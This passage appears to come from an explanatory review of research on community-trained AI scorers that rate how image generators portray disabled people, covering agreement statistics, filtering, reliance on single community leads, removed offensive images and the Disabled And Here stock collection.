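Many preference datasets ask people to choose between two pictures, but the leads found this difficult. They couldn't consistently say whether a picture that made a disabled adult look like a child was worse than one that left out the disability. They also struggled to rate representation separately from image quality, so they gave each picture a single score.

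The researchers used 70% of the ratings to train Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model, and the rest to select the best version. The model takes a picture and its prompt and outputs a score from 1 to 5. Training took less than three and a half hours per community on one graphics processor.

For the main test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each type of disability, such as "A blind person cooking" and "A politician with dwarfism at work". The same three generators made the pictures, and the same leads rated 90–120 of them per community.

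### How well the scorers agreed with the leads

The paper reports two measures of agreement. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of pictures and asks whether the scorer and the lead put them in the same order. If *C* pairs are in the same order, *D* are in the opposite order and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 0.5 means the two rank 75% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages are rough because ties are common on a five-point scale.

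Quadratic weighted kappa also takes the size of each disagreement into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the share of pictures that received score *i* from the lead and *j* from the scorer, and *E* is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares the difference between the two scores, confusing a 1 with a 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing a 4 with a 5. The result is on the same scale as ordinary kappa.

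| | Vision impairment, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (tau) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| LLaVAScore (tau) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Untrained Phi-4 (tau) | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer (tau) | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Community Scorer (weighted kappa) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Training on the leads' ratings improved the Community Scorer. In all three communities, its scores agreed with the lead's ratings significantly better than those of the untrained version of the same model. CLIPScore's scores barely agreed with the leads' ratings, which is unsurprising given the faults of such scores and that CLIPScore was built to evaluate image captions.

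LLaVAScore, which uses a multimodal model to rate how well a picture matches its prompt, came closest to the Community Scorers. The Community Scorers did better in every community, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test sets were small, so the advantage may well be real, but the paper doesn't establish it. The untrained Phi-4 was also a weak baseline, because it gave nearly every picture a 4 or 5. The researchers didn't test a leading model given a written account of the community's priorities, which would be a stronger baseline.

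The scorer for people with vision impairments was the weakest. Its tau of 0.22 means that it ordered only about 61% of pairs as the lead did. Inconsistency in the lead's ratings may be part of the reason. When he rated some of the pictures again six months later, his new scores agreed with his old ones at a weighted kappa of 0.54. A scorer is unlikely to agree with him much more closely than he agrees with himself, but this one reached only 0.24.

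The researchers also report that a scorer was unreliable for one unnamed community that supplied fewer than 300 ratings. The vision impairment scorer took the longest to train, which suggests that it had more data than the others, so it was probably not the unreliable one. The researchers attribute the vision impairment scorer's weaker results to the variety and complexity of that community's preferences. In their experiments, training on even a small number of ratings improved the model, and the gains levelled off at around 300.

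### Filtering out bad pictures

The researchers then used the scorers as filters on the same test pictures, keeping only those with a predicted score of 4 or 5. The untrained model kept 95–100% of the pictures, whatever their quality. The Community Scorers kept 20–50% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2, and 69–90% of those they had rated 4 or 5.

A filter can't do much for a generator that rarely draws the subject well. Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the good pictures and 35% of the bad ones. If 50 of 100 pictures are good, it keeps 40 good ones and about 18 bad ones, so the good share rises from 50% to about 70%. If only 10 are good, it keeps 8 good ones and about 32 bad ones, so the good share is still only 20%.

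Because the filter scores pictures one at a time, it also doesn't measure variety across them, such as the range of school activities that the Kilimanjaro lead wanted to see.

### One person's ratings

The paper calls its data "community ratings", but in each community one person, the lead, made them. The researchers defend this by treating the lead as someone with authority to speak for the group rather than as a sample of its members. The Kilimanjaro lead, for example, earned that authority through a workshop, field trips and months of negotiation before rating anything. The researchers chose advocacy organisations because these already have members, ways of reaching them and ways of settling disputes. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that power within such organisations varies and that no process will include everyone perfectly, but argue that this approach at least lets the community,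 rather than AI developers, decide whose voices count.

This is a reasonable defence of the libraries, which other members helped to shape. It is less convincing for the ratings, because members who agreed on themes might still score 300 pictures differently. The tests can't show whether they would, since the leads supplied both the training and the test ratings. The scorer for Little People of America had the highest tau, although its lead had consulted only board members and committee chairs. A high tau shows that a lead's ratings are predictable, not that they represent 7,500 people. A simple check would be to have a few dozen ordinary members rate 100 of the same pictures.

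Ottobock, a German manufacturer of prostheses, has also used this method. Its *Human reality, not cyborg clichés* (2026) announced two libraries made with Microsoft's software, one for upper limbs and one for lower limbs, containing about 800 images in total. The contributors chose and annotated the images. Zerfass's *Dear AI, here’s how to portray amputees correctly* (2026) describes Paralympic swimmer Andreas Onea leading the upper-limb group. But Ottobock sells prostheses, and it recruited people who use them. Jess Smith, whose pictures kept showing a metal arm she hadn't asked for, might want a library with more images of limbs without prostheses.

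### Pictures the leads never saw

Before the leads rated anything, disability experts on the research team removed pictures they considered highly offensive, to protect the leads from distress. The paper's main text gives "deformed bodies" as the example. The appendices add sexual or violent content, blindfolds on blind people, people with dwarfism drawn as elves, and pictures that left out the disability. The researchers tried each prompt up to ten times to get an acceptable picture. If they failed, they picked one of the ten at random, excluding any that were sexual or violent, so some unacceptable pictures still reached the leads.

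The scorers therefore had few examples of the worst faults, and the researchers warn that they haven't validated the scorers for detecting extreme harm. A company would need another filter to catch faults such as blindfolds and elf ears, which existing safety detectors tend to miss.

Removing "deformed bodies" also gave the researchers some of the authority they meant to leave to the communities. One appendix narrows the rule to missing or merged body parts unrelated to a disability, which should protect most accurate pictures. But if an expert mistook an unusual body for a drawing error, the lead could not object. The researchers could have let each lead choose whether to see the removed pictures. Thieme and colleagues themselves argue that people should have some control over how they engage with negative material.

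### When a preference changes

A scorer keeps applying the standard it learned, even if the community's standard changes. The Kilimanjaro library gained images of farmers within weeks of a dispute over rural scenes. A scorer trained before they were added would not have learned from them.

The lead's second round of ratings raises the same problem. Most changes were by a single point, and in several examples the researchers examined, he lowered his score after noticing a fault he had missed, such as a blindfold or a misused cane. They interpret this as a sign that his judgement had become more refined. If so, the scorer was trained on his earlier, less careful judgements.

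The researchers accept that preferences change. Microsoft's *Project Volano* team describes cultural representation as "shifting and specific". Retraining a scorer needs only a few hours of computing, so most of the time would go to consulting members again and rating new pictures. Putting a date on each scorer and promising to repeat the ratings every year or two would help prevent a company from citing a community's approval long after its members had changed their minds.

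### Disabled And Here

Communities can also publish images for people to use directly. The *Disabled And Here Collection* is a disability-led set of free stock photographs and illustrations of disabled Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Affect the Verb made it in response to media portrayals that mostly show white children and elderly people as objects of pity or inspiration. The people in it vary in body size, sexual orientation, gender identity and diagnosis, and some have no diagnosis.

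The collection doesn't try to represent all disabled people in proportion, and it doesn't need to. An editor who wants an ordinary picture of a disabled person can use one immediately, without a generator or a scorer. According to Wikimedia Commons' *Category:Images from Disabled and Here*, everyone in the photographs signed a release form, so each picture shows a real person who agreed to appear. But a fixed collection can't supply every scene. Someone who needs a picture of a blind woman pouring milk with a finger in the glass will probably have to photograph or generate one.

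Anyone may share or adapt the pictures if they credit the collection, and Affect the Verb asks for captions that say "disabled person" rather than "person with a disability". An editor can easily do both in a caption, but users of a generator trained on thousands of photographs have no practical way to credit the people in them.

Community Libraries give contributors more control than web scraping does, because the organisation owns the library, sets the terms of use and can remove a photograph if someone withdraws consent. But removing a photograph doesn't delete copies that developers have already downloaded, or undo its effect on models already trained on it. The benefit to image generators is also unproven. Thieme told Zerfass that models can learn from much less data if its quality is high, but in their paper Thieme and colleagues leave the question of how the libraries can best improve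 a model to future work.
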